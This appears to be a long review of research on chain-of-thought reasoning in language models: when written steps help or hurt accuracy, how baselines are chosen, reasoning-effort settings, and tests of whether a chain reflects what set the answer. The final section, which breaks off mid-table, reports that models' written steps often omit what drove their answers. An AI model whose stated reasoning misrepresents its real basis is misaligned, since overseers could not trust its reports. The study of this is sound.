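Sprague and colleagues write that questions involving an equals sign account for "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU. Kurtulush later cites 95% as if it were the overall figure, but it is near the top of the range. Across the 14 models, the share ran from 10% to 100%, with a median of about 62%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was 94% of a gain of only 1.9 points. The evidence from MMLU Pro is stronger. About 40% of its questions involved an equals sign, and their median share of the gain was 89%.

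### Making a plan and carrying it out

To solve a word problem, a model has to work out what to calculate and then do the calculation. Sprague and colleagues separated these two stages by having models first write a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics and a list of logical statements for logic puzzles. If someone's count of 48 people was 20% too high, for example, the plan could be a line of Python that divides 48 by 1.2. The model then either answered at once or worked through the plan in writing. In a third version, a conventional program executed the plan. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o:

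| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K with larger numbers | ContextHub | FOLIO (logic in ordinary language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 39.3% | 17.4% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 94.2% | 52.2% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Plan, then a program | 90.5% | 70.4% | 90.7% | 62.6% |

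On GSM8K, an ordinary chain of thought added 61 points to the direct score, while a plan followed by a direct answer added fewer than 7. The model could usually write down the right calculation but couldn't carry it out without writing out the steps. Similarly, in the 2022 experiment, PaLM and LaMDA gained little on GSM8K when they wrote only an equation before answering.

Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out a plan. The evidence for this is clear for arithmetic but less so for logic. On the logic benchmark ContextHub, the plan alone supplied 12 of the 15 points that GPT-4o mini gained from an ordinary chain, but only 3.5 of the 17.5 points that Llama 3.1 70B gained.

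They also describe chain of thought as a poor but universal substitute for a symbolic solver, a program that carries out formal operations exactly. The solver was far more accurate on problems with large numbers and on ContextHub. On ordinary GSM8K problems, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini's own chain, since the arithmetic is easy enough for the model. On FOLIO, a quarter of the model's plans failed to run, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses. A model can work from a loosely worded plan that a solver would reject for not being in exactly the right format.

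### More steps to do, more to gain

None of the 14 models was a reasoning model, and the team did not limit the length of their direct answers. Kurtulush ran a smaller but stricter comparison in 2026, which limited direct answers to 32 tokens (64 on MATH) and chains of thought to 2,048. Each model answered 800 questions per test both ways. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
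|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +68.0 | +67.5 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.9 | +58.6 | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | +53.9 | +55.4 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

Written steps did not lower accuracy on MMLU or ARC-Challenge for any of the three models. Kurtulush had predicted that they would, because the steps would add text but no computation that the model needed. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the effect of steps ranged from a gain of 23 points to a loss of 29. The "direct" answers on HumanEval could run to 256 tokens, since a program takes space to write.

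Kurtulush also sorted the mathematics problems by how many operations they need in sequence, using the number of equations for MATH and the number of calculator steps for GSM8K. For Qwen-2.5-32B, direct answers became much less accurate as the number rose, while chains of thought hardly changed:

| Steps needed | MATH, direct | MATH, chain | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
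| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The gain on MATH grows from 43 points on one-step problems to 67 on the longest. A limit on how much sequential work a model can do in a single pass would produce this pattern, though problems with many equations may also be harder in other ways. The last row for GSM8K covers only 14 problems, so 7.1% means the model got one right.

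Other labels in the study are less reliable. Kurtulush assigned each test a type of computation, such as following a chain of operations or comparing sets, and had another model label 964 questions independently. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.7. Kurtulush also reports a correlation of 0.66 between depth and gain across the 15 combinations of a model and a test. But Kurtulush gave each test one of only two depth values, so the correlation mostly reflects the larger gains on mathematics than on MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

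The gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge may also be small because the models saw these widely copied questions in training. They already answered 82–95% of the ARC questions correctly without written steps, which left little to gain. Memorised answers do not explain the large gains in mathematics, because the three models still gained 60 to 65 points on a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers. On this version, Qwen-2.5-32B's score without steps fell by 9.5 points and its gain from steps rose, so memorised answers had, if anything, made the steps look less useful.

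### What counts as a direct answer?

A hard token limit on direct answers is unusual. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons of written steps with direct answers and found that only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the researchers asked for the answer alone, showed examples with answers only, or just posed the question, and did not limit the length of the response. If a model writes out its working in the direct-answer condition, the comparison underestimates the gain from written steps.

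To measure this error, the team compared the chains of thought of 29 open models with two baselines, requested answers and forced answers. The team began each forced answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens. On GSM8K, the models ran past 16 tokens in an average of 43% of their requested answers, with a range from 0% to 100% across models. In a sample read by a judge model, 63% of these long answers contained a step towards the solution, and most of the others only added text such as a restatement of the question.

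The wording of the request also affected how much the models wrote. When the prompt didn't mention working, nearly every GSM8K answer was long. When it forbade working "under any circumstances", a third were still long. Accuracy on requested answers was higher when the models wrote more, while the average accuracy of forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% whatever the wording.

The effect was especially large for Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. On 398 problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, a chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced ones.

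A simple calculation accounts for most of this difference. Let C be the accuracy with a chain of thought, F the accuracy of forced answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose that long answers are as accurate as chains of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The accuracy of requested answers is then w × C + (1 − w) × F, and subtracting this from C gives

gain over requested answers = (1 − w) × (C − F)

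Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the problems without being prompted for steps, so the formula predicts that prompting would add 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. This is close to the measured gain of 2.7 points, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.9. The gain from prompting was small because the written steps, which raised accuracy by about 16 points, were already present in most answers.

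The correction is approximate because long requested answers gave much of the benefit of a chain but not all of it. Across the open models, they were right 38.0% of the time on MATH-500, compared with 46.9% for full chains and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. The correction also failed on HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, because a long answer there may just be a long name.

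Since models differ in how much they write unasked, the choice of baseline can change which of them seems to benefit more. This happened for about one pair of models in five. Two larger models on GSM8K make a clear example:

| Model | Long requested answers | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.3% | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 38.8 | 60.6 |

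Against requested answers, the two models benefit about equally, with Mistral slightly ahead. Against forced answers, Llama gains 20 points more.

The baseline can even change whether a technique seems to help. When the team put five example questions, with answers but no working, before each GSM8K problem, the accuracy of requested answers fell by 5.7 points and that of forced answers rose by 2.9. Requested answers became less accurate because the examples nearly stopped the models from writing out their working, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%. This lowered accuracy by more than the examples otherwise raised it.

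The best baseline depends on the purpose. A company that plans to ask its model for short answers should measure the gain against requested answers, because its customers will get those. Forcing an answer comes closer to testing the model without written steps, but the forcing can itself change the result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely showed any working on MATH-500, yet it got 36.2% right when asked for an answer and 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it.

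### The 2024 pattern on newer models

Sprague and colleagues requested direct answers without forcing them, but they checked where in the reply each answer began. On average, it began within about the first 70 characters, which leaves little room for intermediate steps. Ariel and colleagues retested the main conclusion on BIG-Bench Hard, using both requested and forced direct answers as baselines. Written steps raised accuracy on algorithmic tasks by 14.5 points more than on language tasks when compared with requested answers, and by 18.2 points more when compared with forced ones.

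Their results on four tests also show how much the gain now varies with the model. Each cell gives the gain over requested answers and then over forced answers:

| Test | Median of the open models | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.6 / 59.0 | 25.8 / 27.8 | 1.4 / 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 31.0 / 43.6 | 25.5 / 40.4 | 3.3 / 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 20.5 / 23.7 | 20.5 / 26.4 | 8.0 / 16.2 |
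| HotpotQA | 1.6 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 8.4 | 2.4 / 2.0 |

The Qwen4-Max figures are based on only 100 questions per test and a stricter scoring rule, so its MATH-500 figures differ slightly from those above.

Gains in percentage points shrink as direct answers improve, even if written steps fix a larger share of the remaining errors. Qwen4-Max got 90.2% of the GSM8K questions right when forced to answer directly, so it could gain 9.8 points at most. With a chain of thought it reached 96.3%, a gain of 6.1 points that removed 62% of its errors. PaLM gained 39 points on the same test in 2022, which removed 48% of its errors.

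### The value of the prompt and the value of the steps

A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" can only help if it changes what the model writes. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School reported on "the decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting" after asking models each question 25 times. According to a summary by Ariel and colleagues, the prompt still helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models. The Wharton team compared the prompt with plain questions and with requests for the answer alone, and a model can write out steps in reply to either. Their study therefore measured what the instruction adds to a model's usual behaviour, rather than how much accuracy would fall if the model wrote no steps.

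*ReasonLab* (2026) separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the steps more directly. It compared prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. Prompts that told the model to think step by step, make a plan first, take on a role or look for an analogy each raised accuracy by a few points. Two techniques that did not ask for reasoning gave no improvement. One of them simply repeated the prompt, so the longer prompt does not explain the gains. The exact instruction mattered little as long as it got the model to reason. The gains disappeared on models that reason by default, but turning on built-in reasoning still raised accuracy by 2.1 to 12.7 points, depending on the model, according to Ariel and colleagues' summary of the paper.

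Eight of Ariel and colleagues' own models have a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off. Their average scores on GSM8K were:

| How the models answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forced answer, reasoning mode off | 43.1% |
| Requested answer, reasoning mode off | 56.6% |
| Prompt for a chain of thought, reasoning mode off | 95.5% |
| Reasoning mode on | 84.6% |

The reasoning mode did worse than the prompt mainly because some models wrote for too long. About 11% of replies reached the 30,720-token limit, and the researchers counted those as wrong. Even so, the mode added 41.5 points to the score for forced answers.

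The value of prompting has declined more for some models than for others. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) tested models on writing short programs. GPT-4o gained little or nothing from a chain-of-thought prompt and sometimes did worse. Qwen models still benefited substantially from explicit prompting, and Qwen2.5 gained a lot from worked examples.

### Turning the reasoning up or down

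The newest commercial models often let users choose only the reasoning effort, a setting that influences how much the model writes before it answers. Comparing low and high effort in one model holds training constant, but it compares fewer steps with more steps rather than steps with no steps.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) with 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or reordering a string of letters. The tasks came in groups of four close variants. A model answered each variant four times and passed the group only if all 16 answers were correct.

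Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the groups on mathematics and algorithms with high effort and 55.1% with low effort. On vision tasks the difference was only three points, 69.9% against 66.8%. The gain was again larger on tasks with exact rules, in a model two years newer than GPT-4o. But the strict scoring magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors were independent and equally likely on every attempt, a model would pass 97.5% of the groups with an accuracy of 99.8% per attempt, and 55.1% with an accuracy of 96.3%. The extra steps may therefore have corrected only a few answers in a hundred, though that still matters to someone who needs the model to be right every time.

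A small amount of reasoning often gave most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of all groups when it wrote no reasoning and 44.7% with high effort, and low effort gave 78% of that improvement. The benefit also varied between models for no obvious reason. Lowering the effort from highest to low reduced the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon by 18 to 20 points each, but that of GPT-6 Astra by only 2.5, and Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both settings. Effort settings have no common scale, so at "low" one model may reason at length and another hardly at all. Argon's reported reasoning token count at low effort was zero.

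On other visual tasks, more effort helped some models and not others. In *CaveBench* (2026), a set of six-step questions about images of physical apparatus, high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested four models at every effort level on 125 interactive spatial puzzles, and only some of the models improved with more effort.

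*TuringSpace* also shows why comparing different models is a bad way to judge how much written steps help. Across ten models at medium effort, those that wrote more reasoning did worse. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, used 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and succeeded 32% of the time. Weaker models may need more attempts at each puzzle, so this correlation does not mean that writing less would help them.

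Outside mathematics, reasoning modes can make models much slower with little gain in accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict how individual people answered survey questions. Turning on the reasoning mode changed accuracy by at most two points for any model and made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower. The predictions correlated somewhat better with the real answers, so reasoning may have a small benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

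Written steps do not always raise accuracy on tasks with exact rules. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. These tasks are as symbolic as arithmetic, but Gemma 4 31B scored about the same with and without its reasoning mode on four of them. It already answered nearly all the questions in those four tasks correctly without reasoning, so there were almost no errors left to correct. Qwen3.6-27B did better without its reasoning mode when the prompt contained one example.

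## When do written steps lower accuracy?

Written steps lower accuracy mainly when a model can already answer well without them and writing gives it new ways to fail. The model may never finish a long proof, lose information by describing a picture in words, make mistakes in unnecessary steps, or get stuck on an irrelevant detail. These losses differ from the collapse in accuracy Apple researchers reported on hard puzzles, where direct answers failed too. Some of these losses appear in large commercial models, but researchers have found others only in small models trained for a single task.

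### Long proofs about a narrow range of problems

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that writing out a proof step by step helps a model decide whether a statement is true only for some kinds of statement. They built PITA, a collection of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple claims with words such as "and", "or" and "if". They fine-tuned some models to write a proof and then the verdict, "true" or "false", and others to give only the verdict. They trained all the models on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

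The team describes each set of statements by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of different stages a proof goes through before the verdict, including dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, counting those that differ only in variable names as one.

The deepest set uses the pigeonhole principle, the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A person can see this by counting, but propositional logic has no numbers, so a proof may have to check the possible arrangements one by one. Three pigeons can occupy two holes in 8 ways, and five pigeons can occupy four holes in 1,024. In PITA's version, each pigeon can use only some of the holes, and the statement includes only some of the pairs that might share one, so the statement can be false.

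The pigeonhole results come from the Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, and the others come from the one with 32 billion.

| Statements | Breadth and depth | Direct answer | Proof first | Proofs that never reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | Broadest | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "if … then" | Broad | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Whether a claim appears in a list joined by "or" | Narrowest | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
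| Pigeonhole | Narrow and deepest | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Writing out a proof raised accuracy on the broad sets and lowered it on the narrow ones. On pigeonhole statements, accuracy fell by an average of 47 points, and Tong and colleagues put the largest drop at 50. About half of these proofs reached the model's 32,000-token limit without a verdict, and the team counted them as wrong. The finished proofs were right only about 72% of the time, so unfinished proofs explain much but not all of the loss.

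The proportions of true and false statements differed between training and testing, which distorts some of these scores. In the "if … then" set, 99% of the training statements were true, but only 14% of the test statements were. The direct model had learned to answer "true" too often, and weighting true and false statements equally reduces the gain from proofs from 42 points to between 7 and 11. On the pigeonhole test, always answering "false" would have scored 87%. But the direct model correctly classified every true statement and 81% of the false ones, so it was not just giving the more common answer.

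Training on proofs also gives a model more text to learn from, so the team controlled for this. They further trained models that had already learned to write proofs, some to give only the verdict and others to keep writing proofs, with about the same amount of training text for each group. Proofs still helped on the broad sets and hurt on the narrow ones, although the pigeonhole result came from a very small model and varied widely between runs.

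Direct answers may have done well on the narrow sets because those problems have shortcuts. A model can search a list for a claim in a single pass, while a written proof takes the list apart piece by piece. The 51,000 pigeonhole statements come from only 36 sets of conditions, with the parentheses moved around, which doesn't change whether a statement is true. A model that has seen one version with a short proof could recognise another version without proving it. These results don't contradict the theorems about tasks that one pass cannot do, because those theorems apply when no shortcut exists.

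Tong and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simpler task, in which a one-layer network had to determine whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate chains. Doubling the network's width roughly doubled the length of the chains it could learn when it answered directly, but increased that length only about 1.4 times when it first listed the symbols in a chain. Longer lists made it harder for attention to pick out the relevant symbols. With more chains, however, the direct version became much less accurate on pairs further apart than those in training, while the version that wrote the list stayed accurate. The results show that a long trace can dilute useful information, but they don't explain why so many pigeonhole proofs never ended.

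The PITA models learned from fixed proofs that a search program wrote. They were not trained with reinforcement learning, which might have taught them to stop or to find a shorter method. The proofs were also in a formal language, so the results may not apply to reasoning models that write ordinary sentences.

### Patterns that are hard to put into words

People sometimes do worse at a task when they think in words. In an experiment from 1990, people who had described a face were worse at recognising it afterwards. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used such findings to predict that a chain of thought would lower a language model's accuracy on tasks where thinking in words makes people worse, if the reason also applies to models. Limited memory, for example, would not apply, because a model can keep far more text in its context than a person can keep in mind.

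Three tasks met both conditions:

- **Artificial grammar.** The model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and has to say whether a new string follows them too. The wrong strings differ from a correct one by a single letter.
- **Faces.** The model sees a face and has to find the same person among five others. All the faces match the same description of age, hair, eye colour and so on, so a description in those terms can't tell them apart.
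- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the right group 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has its own colour, so remembering the colours gives a perfect score.

The first figure in each cell is for direct answers and the second is for answers with a chain of thought. The last column gives the average number of passes through the list a model needed to sort all ten vehicles correctly.

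| Model | Grammar | Faces | Passes through the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% / 64.4% | 64.0% / 51.2% | 2.9 / 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% / 62.7% | 44.0% / 29.6% | 2.4 / 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% / 67.7% | 97.8% / 94.8% | 2.3 / 6.4 |

When classifying the vehicles, GPT-4o with a chain of thought kept getting about eight out of ten right, the score the general rule would give. By then its context contained all the correct answers, but the written reasoning apparently led it to rely on the rule instead of looking them up.

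GPT-4o's accuracy on the grammar task fell by 23.1 points when it wrote out steps. The study's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares two models. GPT-4o got 94.0% of a sample of 440 problems right with direct answers, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 57.7%. Because the two models differ in more than the written steps, GPT-4o's own drop is better evidence of the steps' effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss on this task.

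Liu and colleagues also chose three tasks where they expected a chain of thought to do no harm, because models have different limits from people. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water, and it helped most models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. On the third task, judging whether two statements contradict each other, GPT-4o improved from about 50% to over 90% on most of the problems. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best direct answers, lost about 5 points on the same problems. The researchers concluded that a chain of thought can do harm only if the direct answers are reasonably good. It can therefore help one model and harm another on the same task, which makes their rule less precise.

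All these models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether current reasoning models still do worse on faces or hidden grammars. Newer models show similar losses on other tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking raised accuracy on questions about what people mean in social situations, where the literal reading is misleading. It lowered accuracy on trick questions about the scope of a word and on everyday physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

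Improving the quality of written reasons does not necessarily stop them from lowering accuracy. Lalmas (2026), in *The Disconnect Between Better Descriptive Reasoning Trace Quality and Recommendation Effectiveness*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to recommend Amazon products. Writing out reasons made the recommendations worse under both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Using product titles instead of code numbers made the reasons much better grounded but did not remove the loss. A more detailed reward recovered part of it.

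### More steps than the problem needs

A chain can be too short, so that each step is too hard, or so long that extra steps add more errors than they prevent. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, measured this balance on additions such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7. A model can do the six additions one at a time or group them into two steps of three. The researchers trained small GPT-2 networks on solutions of different lengths and could tell a network how many additions to do per step. One network had these scores on sums with 24 additions:

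| Number of steps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

In other tests, accuracy also fell when the chain was too short. The best chain was longer for longer sums and shorter for networks with more layers, which could do more additions in one step.

Their theory treats each step as two tasks, choosing the next part of the problem and solving it. With N steps, accuracy is proportional to

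((1 − σ) × (1 − E))^N

where σ is the probability of choosing the wrong part and E is the probability of solving it wrongly. Smaller steps reduce E but increase N. Suppose σ is 1% and E is 0.1% for one addition, 1.6% for four together and 14.4% for twelve. For 24 additions, 24 small steps then succeed 77% of the time, six medium ones 85% and two large ones 72%.

Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on the hardest problems in MATH. They sampled 60 solutions of varying length for each of 30 problems per model. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for the one with 72 billion. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. This gap probably overstates the benefit of a shorter chain, because the team picked the best length after seeing the results and used only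 30 problems.

Reinforcement learning can shorten chains that are longer than necessary. In the addition experiment, it moved the network towards five steps, the shortest and most accurate length in its training mix. A larger model's answers also became shorter on average while it trained on programming problems. R1-Zero's chains grew during similar training, but it started with short chains and harder problems. This may explain the difference, since training favours whatever length earns more reward.

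Other researchers also find that accuracy peaks at a certain length and then declines. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports such a peak across ten logic and tracking tasks, including for models trained by reinforcement learning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the decline to the limited capacity of a model's attention, rather than to an error rate that depends on how hard each step is.

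*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled several chains for the same question. The longest were on average 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than randomly chosen ones, and on mathematics the shortest were 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than randomly chosen ones. However, the extra length may not have caused the errors. A model that is struggling may write more and also get the answer wrong, in which case stopping it earlier would not help. The addition experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the length.

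Limiting the length of the reasoning can also help larger models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people know or believe. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning, and limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. The models often started from the multiple-choice options and produced a justification for one. They did better when they had to work out an answer before matching it to an option.

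### An apple, an orange and a 61% probability

Extra reasoning can also give a model more opportunities to use information it should ignore. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested this with very easy questions. In one, you have an apple and an orange of unknown variety, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The model has to answer how many fruits you have, which is two regardless of the probability.

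The researchers wrote 2,500 such questions, each with one to five irrelevant statements about numbers. The answer was always two, whatever the varieties were. To vary the length of the reasoning, they asked the model in one test to use a set number of tokens, starting from zero. In the other, they let the model decide how much to write, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length.

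On questions that included irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every answer right without reasoning, but only about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. Its chains often started with the irrelevant numbers, moved to the simple answer and then returned to the numbers. When the distraction was Python code instead, accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable on the questions with numbers, and it improved with more reasoning on those with code.

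When DeepSeek-R1 chose how long to reason about questions with five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. A LessWrong commenter on *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* objected that confusion might cause both the long answers and the errors. This is plausible for R1, since the drop did not appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4, which got worse on the same questions when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

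Familiar wording can mislead a model as well. Gema and colleagues described a room where the probability that two people share a birthday is 50.7%, and asked how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and started to solve it. Adding more irrelevant statements helped o3, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 answered without reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with hours of study. This correlation fell to 0.22 with the longest reasoning, and the predictions depended more on plausible but less useful factors such as sleep and stress. With 16 example students in the prompt, the correlation stayed at 0.84 or higher at every reasoning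 length.

The researchers designed these tasks to find failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

### Simple questions with little room to improve

If a model already gets nearly everything right, written steps can correct few errors but can still introduce new ones. *SyntaxBench* found such a loss when Qwen3.6-27B had to decide whether strings of letters were palindromes, which read the same in both directions:

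| Solved examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Reasoning helped on this task when the prompt contained no examples. Adding one example lowered the score by nearly 14 points with reasoning, but by only 2 without it. DeepSeek likewise found that examples in the prompt made R1 worse. With four examples, nearly all the extra errors with reasoning were on real palindromes. The model recognised 91% of them without reasoning and 77% with it, and it correctly rejected nearly all other strings either way.

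*SyntaxBench* attributes the loss to interference from the reasoning text, but turning on reasoning mode also changes the prompt format and output length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text. The model's high starting score left little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why it started to miss palindromes.

### How much applies to larger models?

In the clearest of these cases, direct answers were already good, with accuracy ranging from 83% on the pigeonhole statements to nearly 100% on the fruit task. Direct answers are less accurate on most of the mathematics problems where written steps help. But written steps don't always lower accuracy when direct answers are good. When the prompt had no examples, Qwen3.6-27B got 92% of the palindrome questions right without reasoning, and reasoning still raised its score.

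Different causes also need different remedies. Limiting the length of the written steps can help a model that keeps reconsidering its answer, but it would only cut off an unfinished pigeonhole proof sooner. Examples in the prompt corrected the predictions of students' grades but made the palindrome results worse.

The evidence from large models is strongest for irrelevant details and for patterns that are hard to put into words, although those tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters support the existence of a best chain length, but the experiment that controlled length most directly used tiny networks. The large pigeonhole loss appeared in models with at most 7 billion parameters, the loss on recommendations in one with 1.7 billion, and the loss on palindromes in one with 27 billion. These three losses may not occur in the largest reasoning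 models, which have had far more training in what to write and when to stop.

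## Does the answer depend on what the steps say?

A model's answer often depends on its written steps, especially when the model could not have answered without them. But models also write steps that hardly affect the answer, and they often leave out things that do affect it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. Some researchers test it by altering the steps to see whether the answer changes. Others put a hint in the question and check whether the steps mention it. Still others replace the steps with dots or irrelevant text to see whether their meaning matters or only their presence. A chain of thought can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

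### Cutting the chain short and inserting errors

If a model has in effect settled on its answer before it writes any steps, removing the steps should not change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight tests, writing about four sentences of reasoning before each answer. The researchers cut each chain off after every sentence, asked the model for an answer at that point, and compared it with the answer after the full chain.

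They also had a language model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. This was not among the options, so it picked 4.67%.

The last two columns below show roughly how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

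| Test | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Changes after cutting | Changes after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied heavily on its steps for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. Steps can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, they often changed the model's answer, but accuracy rose by only one point, so they must have introduced nearly as many errors as they corrected.

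A model seems to rely on its steps more when the task is hard for it. On seven of the eight tests, writing steps changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than it changed the larger model's. Lanham and colleagues also gave models of several sizes addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers. The steps changed the answer more often on harder problems and less often in larger models. The researchers had no independent way to observe a model's internal process, so they could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but not show that a chain was faithful.

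An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, as newer models show. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and had the models finish them. In one version, a calculation in the given steps was wrong. These are the results for six of the models, with 100 problems each:

| Model | Correct steps given | One calculation wrong |
|---|---|---|
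| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

GPT-4o mini received a solution containing the error 42 + 14 = 54, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash received a solution in which $7 subtracted from $40 gave $89. Its response labeled this a typo, recalculated $33 and reached the right total. Mistral Large, given the same solution, first proposed to correct any mistakes, then wrote the right number without identifying the wrong one.

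At least in these examples, the larger models kept their accuracy by correcting the wrong step. So when an inserted error leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the step or corrected it. The given steps also came from the dataset's solutions rather than from the models, and a model may respond differently to text it generated.

Other changes to the steps mattered less. Leaving some out lowered accuracy by an average of 2 points, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it by less than half a point. Changing the units, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered it by about 9 points. Some of that loss may be an artefact, because many of the problems don't specify the answer's unit.

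### Steps that barely change the answer

Tests on whole chains can't show which steps matter. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, cut the chain off after it and added the words "The final result is". They then measured how much the change altered the probability of the answer the model had given after its full chain.

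They did this twice for every step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second measurement is necessary because a result may appear more than once. If it does, changing one copy may have no effect while the other is still there. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. With invented probabilities:

| Earlier steps | Probability of the original answer, step intact | Probability, step changed | Effect |
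|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
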